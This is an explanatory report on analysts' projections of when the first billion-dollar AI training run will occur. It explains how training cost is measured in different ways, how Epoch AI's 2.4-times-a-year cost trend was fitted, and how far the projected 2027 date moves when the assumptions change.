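# Analyst projections of the first billion-dollar AI training run

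## What a training run costs, and how a trend becomes a date

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, fitted a trend to the cost of training the largest AI models and found that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. If that trend continued, the first billion-dollar training run would come around the start of 2027. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, and their projection is the best known of several. The date depends on how cost is counted, and other methods can give a figure ten or twenty times higher for the same run.

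### The final training run

A language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly passes text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions improve. The final training run is the single large computation that produces the released model. The 2027 date excludes a lot of computing that comes before this run, including small trial versions, failed attempts, and tests of which ideas still work at scale (the industry calls these "derisking runs").

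Analysts measure a run's training compute, the total amount of computation it uses, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills in its database, gives a rule of thumb for language models: six operations per parameter per training token. A token is a word or part of one. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

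The cost, though, depends on the number of chips and how long they run. AI chips are mostly GPUs, the graphics processors that Nvidia sells, or TPUs, which Google designs but does not sell. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, typically 30–50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Training Llama 2-70B took 1,720,320 chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Records* multiplies these by the chip's peak speed, about 312 trillion operations a second, and by a utilization of 40% to get 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, within a tenth of the count from parameters and tokens.

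It helps to have two ways to estimate the same number, because a developer may publish its chip-hours but not the model's size, or the reverse. For some of the most expensive models, the developer publishes neither, so analysts rely on leaks and press reports.

### Four prices for one run

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, costing $30,000 each, would use 24 million chip-hours to train one model for 100 days. If the chips were Nvidia H100s at 40% utilization, the run would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly forty times the training compute of Llama 2-70B. All totals for this cluster are the author's calculations.

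Acquisition cost is the up-front price of all the hardware in the cluster, here $300 million. The invented price of $30,000 per chip is realistic for a bare H100, for which TechRadar reported analysts' figures of $25,000 to $40,000 at the peak of demand. But chips also need servers and a network to connect them. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's price by about 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network, which together roughly double it. To keep the sums simple, this example assumes the $30,000 covers everything.

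Cloud-price cost is chip-hours multiplied by the price of renting the chips. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI treats as the general industry rate for an H100, the invented run costs $48 million. Developers use this measure too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by $2 to get a training cost of $5.576 million, and added that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The cluster had 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at the invented price of $30,000 each (author's arithmetic). A developer that had to buy the cluster would therefore have needed about eleven times the reported training cost, plus researchers' pay.

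A developer that owns its chips still has them when the run ends. Amortized cost therefore charges the run only for the value that the hardware lost in the meantime, plus electricity where stated. Cottier and colleagues tie the loss to progress in chips. Price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, improves about 1.38 times a year, so a year-old chip is worth about 72% of what it cost. Their working formula is:

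amortized cost = starting value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss, the natural logarithm of 1.38. For the invented cluster this gives about $26 million, or $1.10 per chip-hour. The formula assumes the loss is linear. With compounding, a chip loses 28% in a full year instead of 32%, and the 100-day run costs only slightly less, at $25 million. The age of the chips matters more. If they had been a year old when the run began, the charge would have been $19 million. Electricity adds about $2 million if each chip draws a kilowatt, including cooling, at eight cents a kilowatt-hour.

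Renting the invented cluster costs nearly twice the amortized figure, which is typical. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same study, reports that estimates based on cloud prices were about double the amortized ones on average. The rental price includes electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit. A developer with its own hardware or a private deal pays less than the listed rate.

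Both measures are uncertain because there is no agreement on how fast AI hardware loses its value. Large cloud companies write theirs off over six years, according to SiliconANGLE, but Fortune (2026) reported that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth, which suggests a useful life of about three years. Writing the invented cluster off evenly would charge the run $14 million over six years or $27 million over three. Steady depreciation is itself a simplification, since a chip can become more expensive to rent as it ages. The H100 went on sale in 2022, yet *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, recorded one-year contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave the higher price in its title for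 October 2025. At that price, the invented run costs $66 million.

Development cost is the broadest measure, covering the amortized cost of all the computing behind a model, including experiments, plus the cost of research staff. Cottier and colleagues put total computing at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the hypothetical cluster's $26 million becomes $58 million. Adding 100 full-time researchers for a year at $330,000 each, the study's median for pay and equity, brings the development cost to $91 million.

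Company accounts suggest an even wider gap between the final run and everything else. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. For OpenAI, that is about $500 million out of $5 billion, spread over several models. The spending totals include basic research and unreleased models, so these percentages cannot simply replace the factor of 2.2.

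The last column below shows the invented cluster scaled up until each measure reaches a billion dollars, with the same chip price and 100 days. The figure for development cost assumes that staff costs grow in proportion to computing.

| Cost measure | What it counts | Invented cluster | Chips needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | All hardware, bought up front | $300 million | 33,000 |
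| Development cost | Amortized computing for the whole project, plus staff | $91 million | 110,000 |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours at the rental price | $48 million | 208,000 |
| Amortized cost | Hardware value lost during the run | $26 million | 380,000 |

If a company buys $1 billion worth of chips and trains on them for 100 days, the run costs about $88 million on the amortized measure. A 100-day run would need a cluster worth $11.4 billion to reach $1 billion on that measure. The gap also depends on the length of the run, because doubling the days doubles the cloud-price cost and roughly doubles the amortized cost but leaves the acquisition cost unchanged. For GPT-4 the gap was twentyfold. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and the run cost $40 million amortized. Press reports often omit the cost measure, so "a billion-dollar run" could mean almost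 any of these things.

### From a growth rate to a date

A cost that multiplies by the same factor every year grows exponentially. If it starts at $10 million and doubles every year, it reaches about $10 billion after ten years. On an ordinary graph, the early years look flat and the last few rise steeply. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of the cost, so that each step up the vertical axis is a tenfold increase, called an order of magnitude (OOM). Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate in OOMs per year. Growth of 2.4 times a year is about 0.38 OOMs a year, because 10 to the power 0.38 is about 2.4.

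The same growth can also be expressed as a doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth in training compute for leading language models in all three forms, as five times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOM a year. OOMs are convenient because they can be added and subtracted. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and the performance that a dollar buys grows by 0.17 OOM, which is Epoch AI's current figure for AI chips, then cost should grow by about 0.53 OOM, or 3.4 times, a year (author's arithmetic). Spending grows more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more performance every year. The two trends cover different periods, so this calculation is only a rough check.

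Some models cost several times more than others from the same year, so the points do not fall exactly on a line. A log-linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, and the slope of that line is the estimated growth rate. Because the points scatter, a different sample of models would have given a somewhat different slope, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If one repeated the sampling many times, the method used to compute a 90% interval would capture the true slope nine times in ten.

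The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it assumes that a single straight line is the right description and covers only the years in the data. It also doesn't reflect errors that inflate every cost by the same factor, since these raise the whole line without changing its slope. For the same reason, analysts can know the growth rate fairly well while being unsure of every individual cost. Cloud-price and amortized costs, for example, differ by a factor of two but grow at nearly the same rate.

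To get a date, multiply the starting cost by the growth rate once for each year that passes, and ask how many years it takes to reach a billion dollars. Taking logarithms solves for the number of years:

crossing date = starting date + ln($1 billion / starting cost) / ln(growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is in years. Suppose a model cost $100 million at the start of 2020 and costs double every year. To reach $1 billion, the cost has to grow tenfold, which takes ln(10) / ln(2) = 2.303 / 0.693 = 3.32 years, or until late April 2023. Counting doublings confirms this, since the cost would be $800 million at the start of 2023 and $1.6 billion a year later. These dates and the variations on them below are the author's arithmetic from invented numbers.

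Every projection depends on the choice of a cost measure, a starting point and a growth rate. Switching from amortized to cloud-price cost roughly doubles the starting cost, which brings the crossing date forward by one doubling time, or a year in the example. The cost measure also depends on whether costs are adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's database records costs in 2023 dollars, and with inflation, the cost of a run passes a billion nominal dollars somewhat sooner than a billion 2023 dollars.

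A projection can start from the cost of the most expensive model so far or from the fitted line, which is lower because it describes a typical large model. The starting date can be the model's release or the end of its training, which were seven months apart for GPT-4. Uncertainty about the cost matters more. Cottier and colleagues give their amortized estimates for models trained on GPUs a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the stated figure. Applied to the hypothetical $100 million, that range puts the date a run reaches $1 billion anywhere from April 2021 to January 2025.

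Unlike an error in the starting cost, an error in the growth rate has a larger effect the further the trend is extended. If costs grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 a year, rather than exactly doubling, the crossing date would fall between December 2022 and December 2023, a much smaller spread than the uncertainty in the starting cost produces. With a starting cost of $1 million instead of $100 million, the same range of growth rates would spread the date over three years.

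## Epoch AI's 2024 study and its growth rate of 2.4 times a year

The growth rate of 2.4 times a year is the slope of a line fitted to 41 training costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated all of these costs because developers rarely publish them. The team released the study in mid-2024 with 45 models and later revised it. The figures below are from the revised version except where noted.

### Choosing the models

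The models came from Epoch AI's database, which then held 796 notable machine learning models. To count as notable, a model must have advanced the state of the art on a recognized benchmark, received at least 1,000 citations, attracted a million monthly users, or had similar historical importance. The team kept the 276 models that had an estimate of training compute and appeared between 1 October 2015, which they treat as the start of large-scale machine learning, and 31 December 2023.

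Many of the 276 models were small for their day, and a trend through all of them would mix the leading developers' spending with everyone else's. The team therefore kept only the 41 frontier models, meaning those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It preferred a fixed rank to a percentile because a percentile shifts with the number of small models in the database, while the top ten depends only on whether the large ones are included. The sample includes more than language models. The most expensive model of 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's lab DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, at $600,000.

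To price the hardware, the team collected 142 prices for 24 types of chip from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 52 were for purchase and 90 were for cloud rental.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

The calculation starts with the cost of one chip in a working cluster. For GPUs, the team used the earliest price it could find. Nvidia sells its chips singly and in servers of eight, and the team had both prices for three chip generations. A server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the eight chips inside it. The team applied the average, the factor of 1.64 in the previous section, to chips without a known server price. The factor of 1.23 comes from an Nvidia reference design for an H100 cluster, in which networking makes up 19% of the total cost.

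The team then reduced this cost for the chip's age, using the yearly factor of 1.38, or 0.14 OOM:

value at start of training = acquisition cost / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

For GPUs, the team counted from 90 days after launch, to allow for delivery. Developers seldom announce when training began, so the team usually estimated the date by taking the publication date and subtracting the length of the run, plus 60 days for testing the model and writing the paper. When they did not know the length of the run, they used 33 days, the median of the known lengths.

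The formula for amortized cost in the previous section then gives the value lost during the run. Electricity comes on top:

electricity cost = chip-hours × rated power × share of rated power in use × data-center overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

The team assumed that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average during training and TPUs 43%. Cooling and power distribution add 10% at the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere. Electricity accounts for 9% of the average run's amortized cost, the chips for 44%, the rest of the server for 29% and the network for 17%.

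GPT-4 can serve as a worked example, using this report's own arithmetic. The team estimates that its hardware cost $800 million to buy. Training ended in August 2022. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of training as 90 to 100 days. The chips were reportedly Nvidia A100s, which launched in May 2020. With the 90-day allowance, they had been available for about 1.75 years when training began, so the formula reduces their value to $455 million. Over 95 days of training they lose another 8.4% of that, or $38 million. Adding electricity at the average share of 9% brings the total to $42 million, close to the published $40 million.

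In this calculation, the chips lose $345 million of value before training starts, and none of that is charged to GPT-4's run. That is fair only if the chips had really lost that much value by 2022. The team's own price data leave room for doubt, since they put the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, while the formula implies about $8,500. Starting from $12,500 per chip would raise GPT-4's hardware charge from $38 million to $56 million. But if prices fall that slowly, the chips also lose less value during the run, and using the slower decline throughout would lower the charge to $16 million (author's arithmetic). The price of a new chip is an imperfect guide to the value of a used one, so neither figure is clearly better than the published estimate. However, they show how uncertain an amortized cost is, even when the cluster and the length of the run are well known.

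The team ignored chip failures, which seems safe. During the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, one or two of the 384 GPUs failed each week. Even if every failure had been permanent, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years. Nvidia also repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty.

### Estimating the cost of Google's chips

Google rents out some of its TPUs but has never sold them, so they have no purchase price. This affects 19 of the 41 models. The team estimated a low and a high price for each TPU generation and took the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

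The low estimate is what the chip costs to make. The team put the manufacturing cost of an H100 server at $8,665 per chip, then adjusted for the TPU's speed and age and removed the server's share of the cost. For the TPU v4, which Google announced in 2021, this gives about $2,200. This estimate leaves out the cost of designing the chip, so the true cost must be higher. The high estimate is what a TPU might have sold for, based on Nvidia's prices for chips with similar performance. For the TPU v4, that is about $12,100, which includes a markup that Google avoids by using its own chips. The geometric mean of the two estimates is $5,176, and the results for the other TPU generations were also about $5,000.

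The TPU price matters most for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, yet Cottier and colleagues estimate its amortized cost at $30 million, less than GPT-4's $40 million. They found this surprisingly low and attribute it partly to Google not paying Nvidia's markup and partly to depreciation. Their formula cuts the TPU v4's value by more than half in the two years between its announcement and Gemini Ultra's training.

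If the whole cost scaled with the chip price, Gemini Ultra would cost about $13 million at the low estimate of the TPU's price and about $70 million at the high estimate (author's arithmetic). The high figure would make it the most expensive model in the study by a wide margin.

### The fitted growth rates

The team fitted a log-linear regression to the costs, once for each cost measure. They also fitted the amortized costs without any model trained on TPUs. The growth rates barely changed between the two versions of the study:

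| Costs in the regression | First version (95% interval) | Models | Revised version (90% interval) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | 2.4 (2.0 to 3.1) | 45 | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.9) | 41 |
| Amortized cost, without TPUs | 2.9 (2.3 to 3.8) | 23 | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.7) | 22 |
| Cloud-price cost | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.2) | 40 | 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1) | 36 |

Acquisition cost grew 2.5 times a year in both versions. The intervals look slightly narrower in the revision because the team switched from 95% to 90% confidence. At 90% confidence, the first version's interval for amortized cost would also have been about 2.0 to 2.9 (author's arithmetic). The revision changed a secondary result more, raising the estimated growth in power needed for the largest run from 2.0 to 2.2 times a year and moving the first gigawatt run from 2029 to 2028.

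The interval of 2.0 to 2.9 times a year compounds into a wide range. Over eight years, costs would grow about 260-fold at 2.0, 1,100-fold at 2.4 and 5,000-fold at 2.9 (author's arithmetic).

In the regression for amortized cost, publication date explains 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost (an R-squared of 0.58). Two language models from late 2021 show how widely costs can scatter around the trend line. Megatron-Turing NLG, by Microsoft and Nvidia, cost $4 million in Epoch AI's table. DeepMind's Gopher came out two months later and cost $600,000, though it used about three quarters as much training compute. Megatron-Turing NLG ran on GPUs and Gopher on TPUs.

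Training costs grow faster and fit the trend more closely when only models trained on GPUs are included. In the study's first version, excluding the TPU models raised R-squared from 0.61 to 0.77, and the higher growth rate was statistically significant (p < 0.01). This is probably because Google's cheap chips lower the cost of several of the largest recent models, which flattens the recent part of the trend.

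One argument for preferring the rate of 3.0 is that it uses real chip prices, whereas almost half the data behind the headline rate of 2.4 depends on a guess about what TPUs cost Google. But the 3.0 trend leaves out the models of Google, one of the largest developers, so it describes only what frontier training costs Nvidia's customers. Its sample is also half the size. Cottier and colleagues kept 2.4 as their main result.

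A cruder check is to compare only the record holders. The highest amortized cost rose from $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 2.2 times a year (author's arithmetic). That rate is near the bottom of the interval, but it depends on just two models.

### Why rental prices give higher costs but a similar slope

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), published the cloud-price estimates before the rest of the study came out. Cottier and Rahman led that work too. They began with 138 large models and found enough information to estimate the training cost of 48. For each, they used archived price lists to find what the developer's most likely cloud provider charged for the chips around the time of training. For example, they used Google Cloud's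 prices for Google's labs and Microsoft's for OpenAI.

The team chose the rate for customers who commit to renting for three years. Few developers may sign up for that long, but the team had asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers pay well below the list price, so the discounted three-year rate seemed closest to what a developer would pay.

Comparing these estimates with the amortized ones in Epoch AI's table shows where the gap comes from. The author calculated the ratios, which are rough because Epoch AI rounds its costs to one digit.

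| Model | Year | Chips | Amortized cost | Cloud-price cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | GPU | $90,000 | $160,000 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | GPU | $2 million | $4.3 million | 2.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | GPU | $4 million | $6.4 million | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 2022 | TPU | $200,000 | $1.3 million | 6.6 |
| PaLM | 2022 | TPU | $3 million | $12.4 million | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | GPU | $40 million | $78.4 million | 2.0 |
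| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | TPU | $30 million | $191.4 million | 6.4 |

For models trained on GPUs, renting costs about twice the amortized cost, since the rent also covers the cloud company's overheads and profit. For Google's models the gap is four- to sevenfold, because the cloud price is what Google charges outsiders for a TPU, while the amortized cost starts from an estimate of what Google itself pays. As a result, which model was the most expensive of 2023 depends on the measure used. At cloud prices, Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, and it also used 2.4 times as much training compute.

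The two methods give similar growth rates because both multiply the same chip-hours by an hourly price. Chip-hours have grown enormously, while the ratio between the two hourly prices has stayed fairly steady. GPT-4 came almost four years after RoBERTa Large and cost more than 400 times as much on either measure, but the ratio only rose from 1.8 to 2.0. If the cloud-price trend grows 2.5 times a year and the amortized trend 2.4, the ratio between them rises by about 4% a year (author's arithmetic). In the first version, the team found no significant difference between the two growth rates (p = 0.13).

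This agreement shows that the growth rate does not depend on how the team priced an hour of chip time. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because if the team had the chip-hours wrong for a model, both cost estimates for that model would be wrong by the same factor.

Rental prices also vary, which a single cost figure doesn't show. Three models that all ran on A100s have different hourly rates, by the author's calculations. Stanford HAI's estimate of $3.9 million for Llama 2-70B works out at $2.29 per chip-hour, and the estimate by Cottier and colleagues for BLOOM works out at $1.71. GPT-4's hardware budget would have bought about 26,000 A100s, which makes its rate roughly $1.30.

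### What GPT-4 cost with experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They scaled up the final run by a median factor of 2.2 to include experiments, but had little evidence for that factor. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone used 14% as much compute as the main one. In the BLOOM project, smaller models used about 63% of the total compute. The OPT team estimated that their whole project cost about twice as much as its largest run.

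On that basis, the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million, up from $4 million for GPT-3. The $90 million is essentially the $40 million for the final run multiplied by 2.2, so it is not separate evidence about GPT-4.

To estimate staff costs, the team started with the list of contributors in each model's paper. For most models, they assumed a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the project, with a range from 5% to 80%. They took pay figures from two websites that collect salary data. Pay and benefits, including equity, ranged from $210,000 to $690,000 a year per full-time researcher.

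Staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, hardware 47% to 64% and electricity 2% to 6%. Without equity, the staff share falls to about a fifth to a third. The staff share hardly changed from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284, because spending on chips rose too. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49%. Its paper lists 941 contributors, and Epoch's team suspected it had overestimated how much many of them worked on the model. Cheap TPUs also made hardware an unusually small part of Gemini Ultra's cost.

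If hardware was 47% to 64% of GPT-4's development cost, the total was $140 million to $190 million (author's arithmetic). That total may explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the training cost at "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024). His figure is well above the estimates for the final run, which are $40 million amortized and $78 million at cloud prices. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* gives a leaked estimate of about $63 million, which is between those two. Altman did not say what his figure included, but it fits better if it also covered experiments or staff.

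### Checks against known costs

Cottier and colleagues found only two models for which they could compare an estimate with an independently reported cost.

A large research collaboration built BLOOM with a grant of about €3 million for computing. The final run used 37% of the project's electricity. If spending was proportional to electricity use and the project spent the whole grant, the run cost about $1.2 million. The study's amortized estimate of $0.8 million is below that figure, and its estimate of $2 million at cloud prices is above it.

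For OPT-175B, Meta's training log recorded 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65% too low. The hourly rate in the log is a round number, and since OPT ran on about a thousand A100s, it comes to about $2.50 per chip-hour. That looks like a rental price, which would explain why the cloud-price estimate was closer.

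The amortized estimate was a third below the reported cost for BLOOM and nearly two thirds below it for OPT. Cottier and colleagues accept that their cost estimates may be too low, and that the first billion-dollar run could therefore come sooner than their trend implies. But two models are too few to measure the bias, and neither is much like GPT-4. Both cost a few percent as much, and both teams were unusually open about their hardware. Nobody outside the companies can run the same check on the closed models that matter most to the projection.

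### How far the results move with the assumptions

The team tried keeping the top 3, 5 or 20 models at release instead of the top 10 and got similar growth rates. They also tried other definitions of the frontier, and only one made a clear difference. Selecting the 20% of models furthest above the long-run trend in training compute flattened the cost trend. They rejected this method because it drops many of the early, cheaper models.

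Changing the depreciation rate had no significant effect on the growth rate and only a modest one on costs. At 0.10 OOM a year, costs fell by 15% on average, and at 0.18 they rose by 10%. The effect is small because faster depreciation leaves the chips worth less when training starts, which partly offsets their faster loss of value during training. At 0.18, GPT-4's chips would have been worth 48% of their purchase price at the start of training instead of 57%, but would then have lost value 29% faster, so the charge to the run would have risen by only about 9% (author's arithmetic). Even at 0.30 OOM a year, the average cost rose by 30%. Shifting the assumed dates of purchase and training changed costs by between −4% and +10%.

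The team did not test a depreciation rate as slow as the roughly 0.04 orders of magnitude a year implied by the A100's list prices (author's arithmetic). Slower depreciation would further lower the estimates of amortized cost, and the checks on BLOOM and OPT suggest these estimates are already too low.

Errors in the chip price and the chip-hours matter more. The team ran simulations that varied all the inputs at once, and found that chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of three, GPU prices by a factor of two and TPU costs by a factor of four. For a model trained on TPUs, the 90% range for the amortized cost runs from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, slightly wider than for GPUs. Applying these ranges gives $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra (author's arithmetic), which is too wide to show which model cost more. Acquisition costs are more certain,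 to within a factor of two for GPUs, because they do not depend on the length of the run or on depreciation.

The amortized figures exclude the data-center building, the people who run and maintain it, and the interest on any loans used to buy the chips. No measure in the study includes the cost of acquiring training data. Adding these costs would raise every estimate, but it would change the growth rate only if these costs grew faster or slower than spending on chips.

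## How the 2027 date was reached, and how far it moves

Cottier and colleagues reached the 2027 date by extrapolating from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and had the highest amortized cost in their data, at $40 million. If that cost grows 2.4 times per year, it rises about 28-fold in the 3.8 years to the start of 2027, to $1.1 billion, which the study rounds to about $1 billion. The study gives no other date for reaching $1 billion, so this report's author calculated all the others below, as well as the projected costs.

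With mid-March 2023 written as 2023.20, the formula for the crossing date becomes:

2023.20 + ln($1,000 million / $40 million) / ln(2.4) = 2023.20 + 3.68 = 2026.88

The projected cost is $96 million in March 2024, $230 million in March 2025 and $553 million in March 2026, and it reaches $1 billion in mid-November 2026.

The two versions of the study word the result differently. In the first, Cottier and colleagues wrote that the largest training run in 2027 would cost over $1 billion. The revised version refers to the most expensive "publicly announced" model and to the start of the year. Both statements fit the 2.4-times projection, in which costs rise from $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion during 2027. But if the first billion-dollar model appeared in September 2027, the original prediction would be right and the revised one wrong. The revised wording also excludes any run that a company kept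 secret.

The gap between November 2026 and the start of 2027 is smaller than the uncertainty caused by rounding the inputs. A cost that rounds to $40 million could be between $35 million and $45 million, and that range alone puts the date when the cost reaches $1 billion anywhere from late September 2026 to mid-January 2027. Inflation also moves the date, since if prices rise 3% a year, the cost in current dollars reaches $1 billion in early October 2026.

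### Changing one input at a time

The table shows the 2.4-times projection with only one input changed, except that changing the cost measure also changes the starting cost and, where the study fitted a separate growth rate for that measure, the growth rate.

| Input | New value | Crossing date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million, March 2023, 2.4 times a year | November 2026 | |
| Growth rate | 2.0 (low end of the 90% interval) | November 2027 | 12 months later |
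| Growth rate | 2.9 (high end of the interval) | March 2026 | 8 months earlier |
| Growth rate | 3.0 (models trained on TPUs left out) | February 2026 | 9 months earlier |
| Starting cost | $12 million (0.3 times the estimate) | April 2028 | 17 months later |
| Starting cost | $160 million (4 times the estimate) | April 2025 | 19 months earlier |
| Starting date | August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training | April 2026 | 7 months earlier |
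| Starting model | Gemini Ultra, $30 million, December 2023 | December 2027 | 13 months later |
| Cost measure | Cloud price, $78.4 million, 2.5 times a year | December 2025 | 11 months earlier |
| Cost measure | Development cost, $140–190 million, 2.4 times a year | February to June 2025 | 17 to 21 months earlier |
| Cost measure | Acquisition cost, $800 million, 2.5 times a year | June 2023 | 41 months earlier |

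A projection that starts from GPT-4 could reasonably use the growth rate of 3.0, which is the rate for models trained on GPUs, because GPT-4 was trained on Nvidia chips. The 90% interval for that rate, 2.4 to 3.7, puts the date between August 2025 and November 2026. The study's headline date is at the late end of what its own GPU data suggest.

Counting from August 2022 hardly changes the forecast, because it gives the date the run ends rather than the date the model is released. If a developer again takes seven months to test and release the model, a run that ends in April 2026 leads to a release that November.

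Starting the projection from Gemini Ultra makes the date later or earlier, depending on how the model's cost is measured. By amortized cost, Gemini Ultra was cheaper than GPT-4 and came out nine months later, so the projection reaches $1 billion in December 2027. At Stanford HAI's cloud price of $191.4 million, it is the most expensive model in the data, and the projection reaches $1 billion in September 2025. The dates are 27 months apart because nobody outside Google knows what a TPU costs the company.

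A year before the study came out, the trend in acquisition cost had passed a billion dollars. The date for development cost is the least well supported in the table, because the study estimated that cost for only four models and fitted no growth rate to it. The 2.4 used for it is the growth rate for the cost of the final training run.

### Starting cost and growth rate

The study's abstract gives an interval for the growth rate but not for the cost of GPT-4, although uncertainty about that cost affects the billion-dollar date more. The date varies by three years across the error range for the cost of a model trained on GPUs, and by about 19 months across the interval for the growth rate.

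Cottier and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in the starting cost, because the growth rate follows the growth in training compute, which is well documented. But GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million needs fewer than five doublings to reach a billion dollars, at nine and a half months each. An error in the growth rate therefore has little time to compound, while an error in the starting cost has its full effect immediately. If GPT-4 cost $80 million, the date is one doubling time earlier, at about the start of February 2026, and if it cost $20 million, the date is one doubling time later, at about the start of September 2027.

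If the two errors are independent, their combined range runs from about February 2025 to July 2028, only two to four months wider at each end than the range from the starting cost alone. In 2024, learning GPT-4's actual training cost would have improved the forecast more than adding another twenty models to the regression.

For a more distant target, the growth rate becomes the larger source of uncertainty. The 2.4-times projection reaches $100 billion in February 2032. The error range for the starting cost still moves that date by three years, because it shifts the whole line by a fixed amount, but the interval for the growth rate moves it by almost four, from July 2030 to June 2034. The two effects are equal for a target of about $14 billion, which the projection reaches in late 2029.

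Cottier and colleagues cite cloud prices and news reports as signs that a billion-dollar run may come sooner than their trend implies. The two models with known costs suggest how much too low the estimates may be. BLOOM cost about 1.5 times its amortized estimate, and applying the same correction to GPT-4 would move the projected date of the first billion-dollar run to about the start of June 2026. OPT-175B cost 2.8 times its estimate, and that correction would move the date to September 2025. The Decoder quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying in April 2024 that models then in training were "closer in cost to $1 billion". Cottier and colleagues take this to mean amortized cost.

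The starting figure could also be too high, because the projection starts from the highest of a set of rough estimates, and the highest is more likely than the rest to be an overestimate. The checks on BLOOM and OPT don't test for this effect, since neither model held the record. Underestimation still looks like the more serious problem. GPT-4's cost at cloud prices, the leaked figure of $63 million and Altman's "more than" $100 million are all above $40 million, although none of them measures quite the same thing.

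### The record holder and the fitted line

The growth rate comes from a line fitted to 41 models, but GPT-4 is far above that line. Extending the line itself gives a much later date than 2027.

Epoch AI's published costs allow a rough reconstruction. Its table has 51 models up to the end of 2023, ten more than the study used, with costs rounded to one digit. The author's regression on these costs gives a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the same as the study's. The fitted line is at about $2 million on the date of GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as a typical frontier model of its time. The line reaches only $57 million at the start of 2027 and crosses a billion dollars around March 2030. Starting from the line instead of GPT-4 delays the date by 40 months, more than any other delay in the table above.

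The two dates refer to different events. The fitted line gives the date when an average frontier model will cost a billion dollars. The first billion-dollar run will by definition be the most expensive model yet, so starting from a record holder, as the study did, was right. This assumes, however, that the next record will be about as far above the line as GPT-4 was. Epoch AI's table shows how much that distance has varied among record holders. The last two columns are the author's calculations.

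| Record holder | Released | Amortized cost | Multiple of the fitted line | $1 billion at 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google's translation system) | September 2016 | $200,000 | 30 | June 2026 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | $600,000 | 40 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI Five (plays the video game Dota 2) | December 2019 | $4 million | 40 | April 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | $5 million | 3 | December 2028 |
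| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 20 | November 2026 |

Projecting from four of the five record holders gives a date in 2026. This shows that GPT-4 was not an unusual model to start from, and its distance from the line is close to the geometric mean for all five. The result is not a true test of the method, because the growth rate of 2.4 comes from data up to 2023 and nobody could have used it in 2017.

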